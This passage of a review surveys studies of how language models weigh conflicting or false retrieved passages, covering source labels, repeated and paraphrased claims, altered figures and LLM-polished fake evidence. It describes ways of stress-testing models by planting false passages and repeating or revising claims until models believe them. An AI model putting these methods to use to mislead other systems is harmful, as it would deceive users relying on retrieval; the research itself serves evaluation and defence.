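All six models could nearly always tell which source had the better record, but GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8 hardly used this knowledge when choosing between sources. This is not always a clear mistake, because models also responded to other features, such as the timing of the events described, and Zhang and colleagues do not mark either choice as right while the disagreement is unresolved. Still, the results show that a model's ability to identify the source with the better record is a poor guide to which one it will choose.

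Models can repeat claims from unreliable sources even when told to ignore such sources. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) used documents written in the style of various websites. They described invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, so that the answers could not be in the models' training data. When asked separately, the models all identified the better sources. They then received a document from a poor source, such as a fan fiction site, with an instruction to disregard untrustworthy sources and decline to answer if unsure. GPT-4o and o3 still repeated the document's figure at least 99% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but repeated it in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the type of source.

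The models did much better when a good source contradicted the bad one. Depending on the pair of sources, GPT-4o failed to give the good source's figure 10% to 34% of the time, and o4-mini at most 7%. Learn2Discern mentions only one site per conversation, so its models never had two to compare, which may partly explain their low scores. The comparison is not exact, since Ahdritz and Kleiman warned their models about poor sources and used starker contrasts, such as an encyclopedia against fan fiction.

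Kawada and Kellis found a similar gap between judgment and use when models checked answers instead of sources. On one set of logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the suggested answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them.

### Four prompts

Besides the plain question and the prompt that asks for a rating, Ashkinaze and colleagues tried three other prompts. One asked the model to think step by step, which improved two of the truth-related measures. Another, called "Defense", asked whether the model's original answer had been correct and told it not to change a correct answer. With this prompt, the models kept more of their correct answers, though such an instruction could also lead a model to keep wrong answers it is sure of.

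The "Bayesian" prompt told the model to treat its first answer as its prior belief and the site's claim as new evidence, and to update more for more reliable sources. This improved source discernment, but the models made larger changes overall and abandoned correct answers more often, so their truth discernment fell.

The prompt's name is misleading because the prompt leaves out half of Bayes' rule. As the earlier calculation showed, a model should switch to a source's answer only if the source is more reliable than the model's own first answer. The prompt tells the model to "update significantly" for highly reliable sources, but doesn't mention how sure the model was to begin with. A model that followed this literally would give up a right answer it was certain of whenever a good site was paired with a false figure. About four-fifths of the trials with good sites had this pairing. The rating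 prompt also leaves out the model's initial confidence.

Both prompts differ somewhat from the skeptical prompts discussed earlier, which cast doubt on a passage without asking who wrote it. Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend adding instructions like theirs to RAG systems because they cost little. But the rating prompt raised source discernment only to 0.089. Good sites were also no more accurate than bad ones in this test, so the test cannot show whether better source discernment would lead to more accurate answers.

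Zhang and colleagues got a much larger effect from instructions in three Qwen models, perhaps because the prompt contained the sources' records. They first organized the evidence into a structured list, then added a principle for weighing it. Adding the principle increased the effect of the sources' records by 39 and 47 percentage points in the two 27-billion-parameter models, but the 9-billion-parameter model did not respond in the same way. At least some models can therefore apply information about reliability when told how, even if they do not do so by default.

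### Hearsay, altered figures and newer models

In Learn2Discern, the user reports what a site said, and a model might reasonably discount such hearsay. Models do seem to do this. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models for the probability of a conclusion before and after they read one new sentence, which was introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of the 15 configurations tested, the probability moved 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points less with the second wording.

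But a uniform discount for hearsay would not explain low source discernment. If a model halved every update, the updates would stay in the same order, so the rank correlation would not change. To lower discernment, the discount would have to reduce the influence of good sites more than that of bad ones, or make the model ignore most claims.

Ashkinaze and colleagues also tested the objection directly with GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini. In one new version of the message, they told the model that it had searched the web and verified that the site gave this figure, and in another they presented the claim as a search result.

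| Model | User reports the claim | Model "verified" the claim | Claim appears as a search result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.029 | 0.037 | 0.034 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.023 | 0.014 | 0.002 |

None of these scores differs significantly from zero or from the original version. Each has a margin of error of about 0.044, so the check rules out a large improvement but not a small one. The search result was also only one line with the site's name and figure, without the text, links or date of a real page. Models may judge sources better when given a full page.

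*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* tested four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. Most of them followed a wrong answer nearly as often when the user said a lookup tool had returned it as when the tool returned it directly.

Another objection is that multiplying a right answer by three produces claims unlike most real misinformation, which usually comes with arguments and details and appears on sites willing to publish it. Ashkinaze and colleagues defend their method because they know exactly how false each claim is and can keep the claim separate from the source. Ahdritz and Kleiman came closer to natural conditions with 413 pairs of real news articles, each made up of a Reuters story and one from an unreliable site. They inserted a contradictory detail into each pair, such as the color of someone's shirt, and asked about it.

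The models did worse on the real articles than on the artificial documents. GPT-4o failed to give Reuters' version 29% of the time, compared with an average of 20% for the artificial pairs. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the figures were 24% and 9%, but it declined to answer in 22% of the real cases, so it seems to have very rarely given the unreliable site's version. When asked to explain one refusal, Gemini replied that the Reuters article was more trustworthy. The details inserted into the real articles were artificial too, but these results show no sign that models judge sources better when the text is real.

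The newest model tested in Learn2Discern is GPT-5, and developers have released several generations of models since. Zhang and colleagues told newer models in the prompt how accurate each source had been. When they swapped these records between sources, GPT-5.4's choices hardly changed, but GPT-6 Sol's completely reversed, which shows how much newer models can differ. However, a model that uses such a record perfectly may still not know how reliable a real website is when given only its name. Learn2Discern remains the more relevant test of that knowledge.

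## Source labels and repetition when passages disagree

In Learn2Discern, a model sees one site's claim at a time and can compare it with its own first answer, but a RAG system usually retrieves several passages. When two of them contradict each other on a subject the model knows nothing about, it may have little to judge them by except their sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert deliberately created this situation in *Whose Facts Win?* and found that models consistently favor some kinds of source, but that repeating the less favored source's claim once is enough to reverse the preference.

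### Conflicts about people who do not exist

In one of their conflicts, two tables give different dates of birth for Sarah Kim, a small business owner. The table from the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights gives August 14, 1987, and an otherwise identical table from a social media user gives October 15, 1986. The model has to choose between the two dates.

Kim and Silverbine Heights are both fictional. Schuster and colleagues took 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other things from an earlier collection and changed one detail at a time, which gave them 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts. They also invented the sources, putting fictional towns into common newspaper names, such as "The … Herald", and making up government agencies, social media usernames and ordinary personal names.

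Inventing the facts removes stored knowledge from the problem. Suppose one source gives answer A and is right with probability *r*₁, another gives answer B and is right with probability *r*₂, and the model starts by giving A the probability *p*. If the two sources make their mistakes independently, Bayes' rule gives:

odds of A over B = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *r*₁/(1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂)/*r*₂

A model that has never encountered Sarah Kim has no reason to favor either date, so *p* is 0.5 and the first factor is 1. Its answer should then depend only on which source is more reliable. Models that saw no sources chose the altered detail 49% to 54% of the time, so inventing the details seems to have kept prior preferences small, as intended.

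Similarly, inventing the sources prevents a model from relying on what it has learned about a particular newspaper, so it can use only what it associates with newspapers in general. However, because neither table is right, the experiment can show which sources models prefer but not whether those preferences lead to correct answers.

### Measuring a preference

Schuster and colleagues compared the probability a model gives an answer with and without the source labels:

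source preference = P(A | labels shown) − P(A | no labels)

Suppose a model gives the registry's date a probability of 0.60 without source labels, partly because the registry's table comes first, and 0.72 with them. The preference for the registry is 12 percentage points. With the tables in the opposite order, the date's probability might rise from 0.44 to 0.60, a preference of 16 points, which makes the average 14 points. Subtracting the unlabeled probability removes the effect of other factors that favor a date, and averaging over both orders keeps the position of the tables from favoring one source.

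They tested 13 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) with 3 to 72 billion parameters. All come from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, so none is recent.

### Institutions before individuals

Every model preferred a table with a source to one labeled "No source available". When both tables had sources, the overall order was government first, then newspapers, with named individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Agreement between the models' rankings, measured by Kendall's *W*, was 0.74 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). That corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.72 between any two models' rankings.

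The overall order stayed the same when Schuster and colleagues reworded the instruction or changed the answer labels. The preference for any source over none was less stable. When they left the source line blank instead of writing "No source available", models favored institutions less strongly, and naming an individual had mixed effects.

Among sources of the same kind, models also preferred the more popular ones. They favored newspapers with a circulation of at least 25,000 over those with at most 5,000, and social media users with at least 1,000 followers over those with fewer than 100. The preference disappeared when the same numbers appeared as article IDs, so models were not just choosing the larger number. Other details about a source mattered little, though most models slightly favored local newspapers and people with academic titles.

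A careful reader might decline to choose between two unlabeled tables, since nothing favors either one. Schuster and colleagues tested whether models would decline by adding the option "Can't be answered". Without labels, seven models each gave this option a probability below 3% on average, and only Qwen2.5 32B gave it more than half (59%). If one source is clearly better, labels should make models less likely to decline. Adding labels lowered the probability from 59% to 46% for Qwen2.5 32B but raised it from 46% to 56% for Qwen2.5 14B. The extra option left the order of sources the same in 11 of the 13 models, so the preferences were not just a result of forcing a choice.

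### Preferences in words and in choices

Asking a model which source is more credible is much easier than testing it on thousands of conflicts between sources, and it usually gives the right direction. Schuster and colleagues asked all 13 models about 15 contrasts between sources, which gave 195 comparisons. In 139 of them, the stated preference was in the same direction as the model's choices but significantly stronger. In 38, it was significantly in the opposite direction. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B were the only models whose choices favored young people over old people, but both favored the old when asked.

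The stronger stated preferences are to be expected, since a direct question gives the model only the sources to consider. The reversals are a bigger problem for anyone checking a system by questioning it. They also made the models look more alike than they were, raising agreement between them from 0.59 to 0.77.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch with real sources. The researchers showed twelve models pairs of news stories, research papers or products with equivalent content but different sources, and asked the models to choose the better one. Agreement between these choices and the models' stated rankings varied widely. GPT-4.1 Mini appeared to favor news sources with fewer followers when asked directly, but those with more followers when choosing between stories.

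### The same claim twice

Schuster and colleagues tested whether models' source preferences hold when a claim appears more than once. They paired a government table with a conflicting claim from social media in three layouts. The accompanying table shows the average change in the original preference for each layout.

| Social media claim | Source the models favored | Average change |
|---|---|---|
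| Two identical tables from two users | Social media | 33.9 points |
| One table naming both users | Government | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | Social media | 30.0 points |

All 13 models favored social media in both layouts with a repeated table. Naming a second user in the heading of a single table made little difference, though a second user could be real evidence. Printing the first user's table again had about five times the effect, even though it added no evidence. The models also preferred repeated tables with no source to single tables with one.

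Repetition had less effect when the prompt told models to assess the credibility of the sources and included the sentence "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This usually did not restore the original ranking of sources, except in Llama 3.1 70B.

Schuster and colleagues compare this with the illusory truth effect, in which people judge a statement to be more accurate if they have seen it before. According to *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), the usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process and people take that ease as a sign of truth. But repetition can also make people like something more or think it more important, so a study has to measure those judgments too before it can conclude that repetition specifically makes statements seem truer. The experiment with tables measures only which answer a model chooses, so it shows that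 repetition affects models but not that the cause is the same as in people.

### How much a copy is worth

Suppose the government agency is right 80% of the time and each social media user is right 60% of the time. The agency's report multiplies the odds of its answer by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a user's report multiplies the odds of the other answer by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Against two independent users, the agency's answer still leads by 4 to 2.25. Four independent users would outweigh the agency, because 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 is about 5.1. If one user posts the same claim four times, the factor remains 1.5, so the agency's answer leads by 4 to 1.5.

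Two independent reports of a claim are stronger evidence than one because, if the claim were false, both users would have to make the same mistake, which is less likely than one user making it. A copy adds no evidence because it repeats the first report whether that report is true or false.

Real passages often fall somewhere in between. A blogger may have checked a story or simply rewritten it. Suppose the second user copies the first with probability *c* and otherwise reports independently. If both have reliability *r*, the second report multiplies the odds by:

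[*c* + (1 − *c*)*r*] / [*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*)]

With *r* = 0.6, this factor is 1.5 for an independent report, 1 for a report known to be a copy, and about 1.14 for a report with an even chance of being a copy. A long list of matching web pages may therefore provide little more evidence than the page they were copied from.

### Training a model to discount repeats

Instructions were not enough, so Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to answer as if each table had appeared only once. They used two copies of the model, a "teacher" that stayed fixed and a "student" that learned from it.

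1. They made 1,500 prompts from 12 fictional entities, using only newspapers and named individuals as sources. Each prompt had a second version in which one table appeared twice.
2. The teacher read the version without repetition and gave a probability to each answer.
3. The student read both versions, and training adjusted a small set of added weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
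4. A final 200 training steps used only prompts without repetition, to help preserve the original preferences.

The quantity that training reduced in the third step was:

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is 0 when they are identical. Suppose the teacher gives the two answers 0.70 and 0.30. If the student gives 0.68 and 0.32 without repetition, D is about 0.001. If repetition changes the student's answer to 0.40 and 0.60, D is about 0.18. Nearly all of the loss then comes from the repeated table, so training mainly corrects the response to repetition.

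The test used the other 361 entities, with governments and social media users as sources, neither of which had appeared in training. The trained model also received an instruction to assess the credibility of the sources. These are averages over seven training runs, in percentage points:

| Conflict | Effect of repetition | Preference for government without repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 → 9.6 | 29.6 → 21.5 |
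| Government against social media | 33.2 → 7.2 | 3.4 → 9.1 |

The effect of repetition fell by 79.2% in the first conflict and 78.3% in the second. The model kept 72.5% of its preference for government over no source, while its preference for government over social media nearly tripled. The method preserved the direction of both preferences but changed their size. Because the final test combined training with the instruction, these figures do not show how much training achieved alone.

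A model trained this way might also learn to ignore real corroboration. In the training prompts, a repeated table never came from a new source, so ignoring it was always correct. After training, the model's responses also differed less between prompts where two users each gave a table and prompts where two users were named above a single table. That is sensible if the users copied each other, but if they reported independently, their agreement should count as evidence.

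Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicates would solve the problem in their setting. On the web, however, the same claim may appear in many wordings.

### Paraphrases of one document

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested reworded copies using real web pages about 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. The collection contains 15,058 documents, each cut to its most relevant paragraph, without web addresses or dates.

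On a sample of 200 questions, Naphade gave models more and more evidence against their initial answer. In one condition, each added document was different, and in the other, each was another language model's paraphrase of the same document. The table shows how often each model changed its answer and, when it did, how many documents this took on average.

| Model | Changed: distinct documents | Changed: paraphrases | Needed: distinct documents | Needed: paraphrases |
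|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases changed more answers in every model, although independent documents should normally be stronger evidence. In Llama 3.1 70B, independent documents changed more answers when there were only one or two, but paraphrases overtook them as the number grew.

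The comparison has some weaknesses. The questions averaged fewer than five documents on each side, while Naphade counted changes with up to ten, so the models may have seen more paraphrases than distinct documents. Some of the real documents were also poor evidence. One paragraph that supposedly argued against the economic benefits of diamond mining was a bibliography entry. DeepSeek's 9-point difference is close to what chance could produce with 200 questions, though all four models differed in the same direction.

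The advantage also shrank when the model began with one document on each side. In that setup, distinct documents influenced Llama 3.1 70B more than paraphrases did, though paraphrases still had more influence in some tests of smaller models. The results are good evidence that models fail to discount copies properly, but weaker evidence that copies generally persuade them more than independent reports do.

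Asking a model which document mattered most would not reliably reveal the problem. Naphade removed documents one at a time to find the one with the greatest effect on Llama 3.1 70B's answer. The model identified that document only 26% of the time, compared with roughly 11% for random guessing among about nine documents.

### Why Learn2Discern found so little

*Whose Facts Win?* found a clear order of sources, while in Learn2Discern the correlation between a site's reliability and its influence was only about 0.03. These results may not conflict, because the models had different tasks in the two experiments.

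Learn2Discern used only news sites, so a model had to know how reliable each one was. A general preference for governments or newspapers would not help. In the experiment with invented sources, the name "Civil Registry" already shows the kind of source, and the prompt states a newspaper's circulation when popularity matters.

Stored knowledge also competes with the source in Learn2Discern. Suppose there are two possible answers and a site's reliability rises from 0.6 to 0.9. If a model has no view of its own, the probability of the site's answer rises from 0.60 to 0.90. If the model gives the other answer a probability of 0.95, the probability of the site's answer rises only from 0.07 to 0.32, and the model should keep its own answer either way. This cannot explain the whole result, because models' first answers were wrong in about 64% of Ashkinaze and colleagues' trials. But a model can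 be confident in a wrong answer, and it will then also respond less to the source.

The scores are also on different scales, which makes some of the disagreement look larger than it is. Before training, Gemma 3 4B preferred government to social media by 3.4 points. If it otherwise split its choices evenly, it would choose the government's answer 53.4% of the time and social media's 46.6%. The correlation between an answer having the government label and being chosen would then be only 0.07, about as low as the best source scores in Learn2Discern. A preference can be consistent across thousands of conflicts and still have little influence on each one. But by the same calculation, Gemma's 29.6-point preference for government over no source gives a correlation of 0.59, so the difference in scale doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

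The studies differ mainly in whether a competing passage is present and whether the sources are real, and the first difference may matter more. Khan and colleagues found that models strongly preferred some real news outlets to others when comparing equivalent stories side by side. Ahdritz and Kleiman's models also did fairly well when a real Reuters article contradicted one from an unreliable site, although the writing in the articles may have helped as well as the names of the sources.

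In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) found similar preferences in 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, that searched the web for products, hotels and research papers. The researchers compared pairs in which one item met more of the user's requirements than the other, and counted only cases where the model selected exactly one of them. When the worse item came from a favored site and the better one from a disfavored site, models typically selected the worse item 68% of the time. When the sites were reversed, they selected the worse item 2% of the time. Hiding the sites' names and addresses weakened the preferences, so the names had some influence.

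In these studies of real sources, models chose between stories or items, not between conflicting facts. A model can also strongly prefer a source for reasons other than its reliability. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 Nano favored Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when they gave its name, but only 53% when they gave its handle on X, although the source was equally reliable in both cases.

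Models may often know how prominent a real site is rather than how reliable it is. Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *AuthorityBench*, asked five open models to rate web domains and compared the ratings with PageRank, a score based on links from other well-linked pages. The correlation reached 0.75 for Qwen3 32B. In Learn2Discern, the models' ratings matched expert judgments of reliability less closely, though its selection of sites made that test harder.

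An experiment could separate these explanations by naming Learn2Discern's 132 news sites as the sources of the tables about fictional people. If models favored the more reliable sites there, their weak response in Learn2Discern was probably due to having only one claim to compare with their own answer. Otherwise, they more likely lack enough information about individual sites or do not use what they have.

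## Judging a passage by its content

Source labels are often missing or uninformative. A company's search system may return an unsigned memo, and a web search may return a page from an unfamiliar site. The model must then judge the passage by its text alone. It can compare the text with its stored knowledge or assess whether the text reads like good evidence. Researchers have tested both methods and found that models often accept false passages.

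### Altered facts in real passages

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured how wrong a passage could be before models stopped following it. They collected nearly 1,300 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a real passage that contained the answer. They then changed only the answer in each passage. The altered doses, records and news figures ranged from a tenth to ten times the true value, and the altered years were off by up to a century. For names, a slight change turned Bob Green into Rob Greene, a larger one into Bilgorn Grevalle and a comical one into Blob Lawnface.

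One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. Without a passage, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. The original passage gives 30 mg, and GPT-4o accepted that figure. It also accepted 45 mg when the passage was changed to give that dose, but kept its answer of 20 mg when the passage gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. GPT-4o seems to have relied on a rough range of plausible doses, which let it reject the larger errors but not distinguish 30 mg from 45 mg.

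In general, the further a passage's claim was from the model's own answer, the less often the model followed it. The table separates questions where only the model was right from those where only the passage was right.

| Model | Model right, passage wrong: follows passage | Model right, passage wrong: keeps answer | Model wrong, passage right: follows passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% |
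| Claude 3 Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% |

The remaining answers matched neither the passage nor the model's first answer. Every model followed right passages more often than wrong ones, so the revisions depended to some extent on whether the passage was right. However, the models already knew the answer when the passage was wrong and didn't know it when the passage was right, so a model that deferred more when it was unsure would show the same pattern. These models are several generations old, so the differences between them matter more here than the percentages.

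Wu and colleagues also report a "context bias" of 30.4% for GPT-4o. This is exactly half the 60.8% in the table, apparently because it is calculated as a share of both kinds of question combined.

Adding four more passages on similar subjects made the models less likely to follow the altered one. GPT-4o followed the altered passage 38% of the time instead of 58%, and its acceptance of correct passages fell slightly, from 90% to 87%. Claude 3 Opus improved less, following the altered passage 24% of the time instead of 29%, and its acceptance of correct passages fell more, from 90% to 78%.

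### How far confidence protects an answer

Wu and colleagues measured a model's confidence by the average probability it gave to the tokens in its answer when it had no passage. Models followed the passage less often when they were more confident. This held on all six subjects, but the effect was modest. The slopes ranged from about −0.1 to −0.45, so an increase in confidence from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the rate of following by about 8 to 36 percentage points.

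Confidence would matter much more under the earlier rule of following a passage only when *r* > *p*. If passages varied evenly in reliability from 0 to 1 and a model knew how reliable each one was, it would follow a share 1 − *p* of them, which gives a slope of −1. The line would bend with more than two possible answers, but a model with good reason to be certain should still ignore the passage, which the models in *ClashEval* often did not do.

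Confidence was also a poor guide to whether an answer was right. GPT-4o's average confidence was about the same on news (0.47) as on sports records (0.50), but it got 9% of the news questions right and 63% of the sports records questions.

The prompt's instructions also affected how GPT-4 used the passage. A strict prompt required it to rely only on the passage, and a loose one called for reasonable judgment based on what it knew about the subject. With the loose prompt, GPT-4 followed the passage less often, and its confidence had more influence on whether it did. This agrees with the earlier results on permission to use stored knowledge.

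Wu and colleagues then tried using confidence directly. They compared the probabilities of the model's answers with and without a passage, and kept the answer with the higher probability. But models are nearly always confident when they copy an answer from a passage, so a second version compared percentiles instead. Suppose a model answers 20 mg with a probability of 0.80 and, after reading a passage, 45 mg with a probability of 0.95. The second probability is higher, but the percentile method keeps 20 mg if 0.80 is high for an answer from memory and 0.95 is low for an answer taken from a passage.

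The second version raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4% on a set where the passage was right in half the conflicts and the model in the other half. On the measures used in the table, GPT-4o went from following about 61% of wrong passages to about 21%, and from keeping about 4% of its own wrong answers to about 17%. The gain outweighs the loss when half the passages are wrong, but most real collections have a smaller share of wrong passages. Based on these figures, the method would start to lower accuracy once the passage was right in more than roughly three-quarters of the conflicts.

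### Questions the model cannot check

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, tested how the check depends on what a model knows, using questions from *ClashEval*. They first asked the model each question 32 times without a passage. They counted a fact as highly known if at least 85% of the answers were right, weakly known if some but fewer than 30% were right, and unknown if none were. They then gave the model a passage in which the answer was wrong by 20 to 200 years. In one example, the passage dates a census of an Iranian village to 2106 instead of 2006.

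For highly known facts, models soon stopped following the passage as the error grew. For weakly known and unknown facts, they followed it more than 70% of the time even when the error was extreme. Some of these errors, such as a village census dated 2106, should have been obvious from general knowledge alone.

The stronger models did answer correctly more often when the passage's error was large. GPT-4o answered 23% of questions correctly when the passage was wrong by 20 years and 62% when it was wrong by 200. GPT-3.5 did much worse, going from 2% to 15%. GPT-4o's 62% is higher than the 50% it got right from memory. With only about 60 questions at each distance, this could be chance, but other details in a passage may also have pointed to the right date. In a similar case in *ClashEval*, a passage gave a man's birthplace as "Simpsonsopolis", and GPT-4o correctly answered Simferopol, although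 without a passage it had said Kharkiv.

Zhou and colleagues found high confidence more informative than the averages in *ClashEval* might suggest. In all five models they examined, when a model gave its answer a probability of at least 0.90, the fact was highly known at least 88% of the time. Confidence below 0.70 did not reliably indicate that the model knew the fact. A system could therefore treat high confidence, but not low confidence, as grounds for questioning a passage. Zhou and colleagues combine high confidence with a debate between models.

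Models often have low confidence on the questions where a passage helps most. The next table shows GPT-4o's accuracy in *ClashEval* with no passage and with an unaltered one.

| Subject | No passage | Correct passage | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 8.8% | 97.1% | 88.3 points |
| Names | 44.5% | 99.0% | 54.5 points |
| Dates | 54.0% | 99.0% | 45.0 points |
| Places | 57.5% | 92.5% | 35.0 points |
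| Sports records | 62.8% | 92.1% | 29.3 points |
| Drug doses | 57.8% | 86.3% | 28.5 points |

A short calculation shows why a model cannot do much about this. Suppose a passage is right with probability *r*, the model's own answer is right with probability *p*, and the two make their mistakes independently and never make the same one. They agree only when both are right, so:

P(passage is wrong | it disagrees with the model) = (1 − *r*) / (1 − *rp*)

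If *r* is 0.9, a passage has a 10% chance of being wrong. On a subject where the model is right 90% of the time, disagreement between the model and the passage raises that chance to 53%, which is good reason to recheck the passage. On news, where GPT-4o was right 9% of the time, disagreement raises it only to 11%, because nearly every correct passage also contradicts the model. Comparing a passage with stored knowledge is therefore least useful where retrieval is most needed, and a better-informed model would have the same problem with events after its training.

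### When stored knowledge prevails

A model that knows a fact may still follow a passage that contradicts it. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o followed a wrong passage on 61% of the questions it had just answered correctly. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested newer models to find out when they answer from stored knowledge instead of the passage. The experiment used 450 questions about people and creative works, divided into three equal groups by the Wikipedia page views of their subjects. For each question, the model read one sentence that gave a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong director for a film.

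In one condition, the model received the sentence and the question together. In another, the model first answered the question, and in the next turn the user said that a new source disagreed and provided the sentence. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, the model was told to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

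| Model | Sentence alone: obscure | Sentence alone: famous | After answering: obscure | After answering: famous | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
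| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

The last column covers obscure and famous subjects together and appears to leave out replies that gave neither answer. (The paper's discussion of safety gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for famous facts, but its results show that this is the rate for obscure ones.)

When the sentence appeared alone, the subject's fame hardly mattered except in Llama. Claude followed the sentence on all but about 4 of the 450 questions, even though a few of the false answers were absurd, such as one naming an Assyrian king from around 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Once the models had given their own answers, they followed the sentence less often when the subject was famous, though this was only partly true of Gemini. The instruction to use their own knowledge had by far the largest effect on Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini. When told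 to use only the document, all five models followed it essentially every time.

Jeripity Venkata concludes that the strength of stored knowledge matters mainly when something has led the model to draw on it. That is plausible, but the conditions differ in more than one way. Telling GPT-5.5 in a single message what it had said earlier barely affected it. It still followed the sentence 98.2% of the time, compared with 84.0% when it had really answered in a previous turn. The paper attributes this difference to the structure of the conversation, but only the prompt after a real answer included the words "new source disagrees", which could have made the model more careful. Resistance also explains only part of DeepSeek's low rates after answering, because about a quarter of its replies gave neither answer.

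Every sentence in the experiment was false, but real passages can also correct a model's mistakes, and telling models to use their own knowledge would make them discard those corrections. Without any document, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek 40%, so telling them to prefer their own knowledge cannot raise their accuracy much above those levels.

In the single-message version, Llama was the only one of the five models that resisted the false answer significantly more when its own answer had been right. It gave the false answer 56.6% of the time in those cases, and 83.0% of the time when its own answer had been wrong. For Claude, for example, the two rates were nearly equal, at 93.2% and 95.4%.

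Drawing on other researchers' work, the paper also describes possible mechanisms inside the models, including attention heads (parts of the network that move information between words) that specialize in either memory or context. Jeripity Venkata measured only the models' answers, which cannot confirm what happens inside them.

### Relevance and fluent writing

A model with no knowledge to check a passage against can still consider how the passage reads. In *Three Regimes*, Jeripity Venkata uses this to reconcile two earlier findings. Longpre and colleagues swapped a name in an existing passage, and models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues had a new passage written to support a wrong answer, and models followed it about 96% of the time. A swapped name can clash with the rest of the text, a problem that writing a new passage avoids. However, the two experiments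 also used different models, and *Three Regimes* did not vary the quality of the writing.

An older experiment found that models could treat relevance as a reason to rely on a passage. In *Investigating the Factual Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation*, GPT-4 answered 34.6% of search questions correctly without documents. Its accuracy fell to 21.6% with ten highly relevant documents that lacked the answer, but was 34.4% with ten random documents. The prompt let the models decide whether to use the documents. GPT-4 seems to have ignored those that were plainly off topic, while the relevant ones led it away from answers it already knew. Since the relevant documents need not be false, this shows misplaced reliance on relevance rather than a failure to detect false information.

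In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested false evidence written to be convincing. They had GPT-4.1 turn real news articles into 4,800 false claims across eight subject areas and three levels of difficulty. The easy claims openly contradict the facts, while the hard ones stay close to the original story but distort its conclusion. A language model then wrote supporting evidence for each claim and revised it over several rounds to make it more believable.

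The tested models rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). Because every claim was false, a lower score was always better. These are the average scores for the hard claims:

| Model | Claim alone | First-draft evidence | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.57 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 3.80 | 4.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.15 | 3.39 |
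| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.55 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.69 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, with reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 3.71 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, without reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.08 | 3.36 |

The first drafts of the evidence had little effect, and they made three of the models slightly more skeptical. One round of revision moved every model from disbelief to some degree of belief, and later rounds added less. The quality of the evidence mattered more than the amount, since a single revised piece raised GPT-5's scores by 85%.

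Wan and colleagues also had the models classify the claims as real or fake. On the hard claims, the revised evidence lowered accuracy by 43.8% to 82.5% in relative terms, depending on the model. For example, a model that called 80% of the claims fake before seeing the evidence would fall to about 45% with the smallest loss and 14% with the largest.

The paper's headline figure, an average rise of 93.0% in belief, is harder to interpret. The belief scale starts at 1, so a small increase from a low score is a large percentage. On the easy claims, GPT-5's average score rose by 140%, from 1.19 to 2.86, but was still on the disbelief side of the scale.

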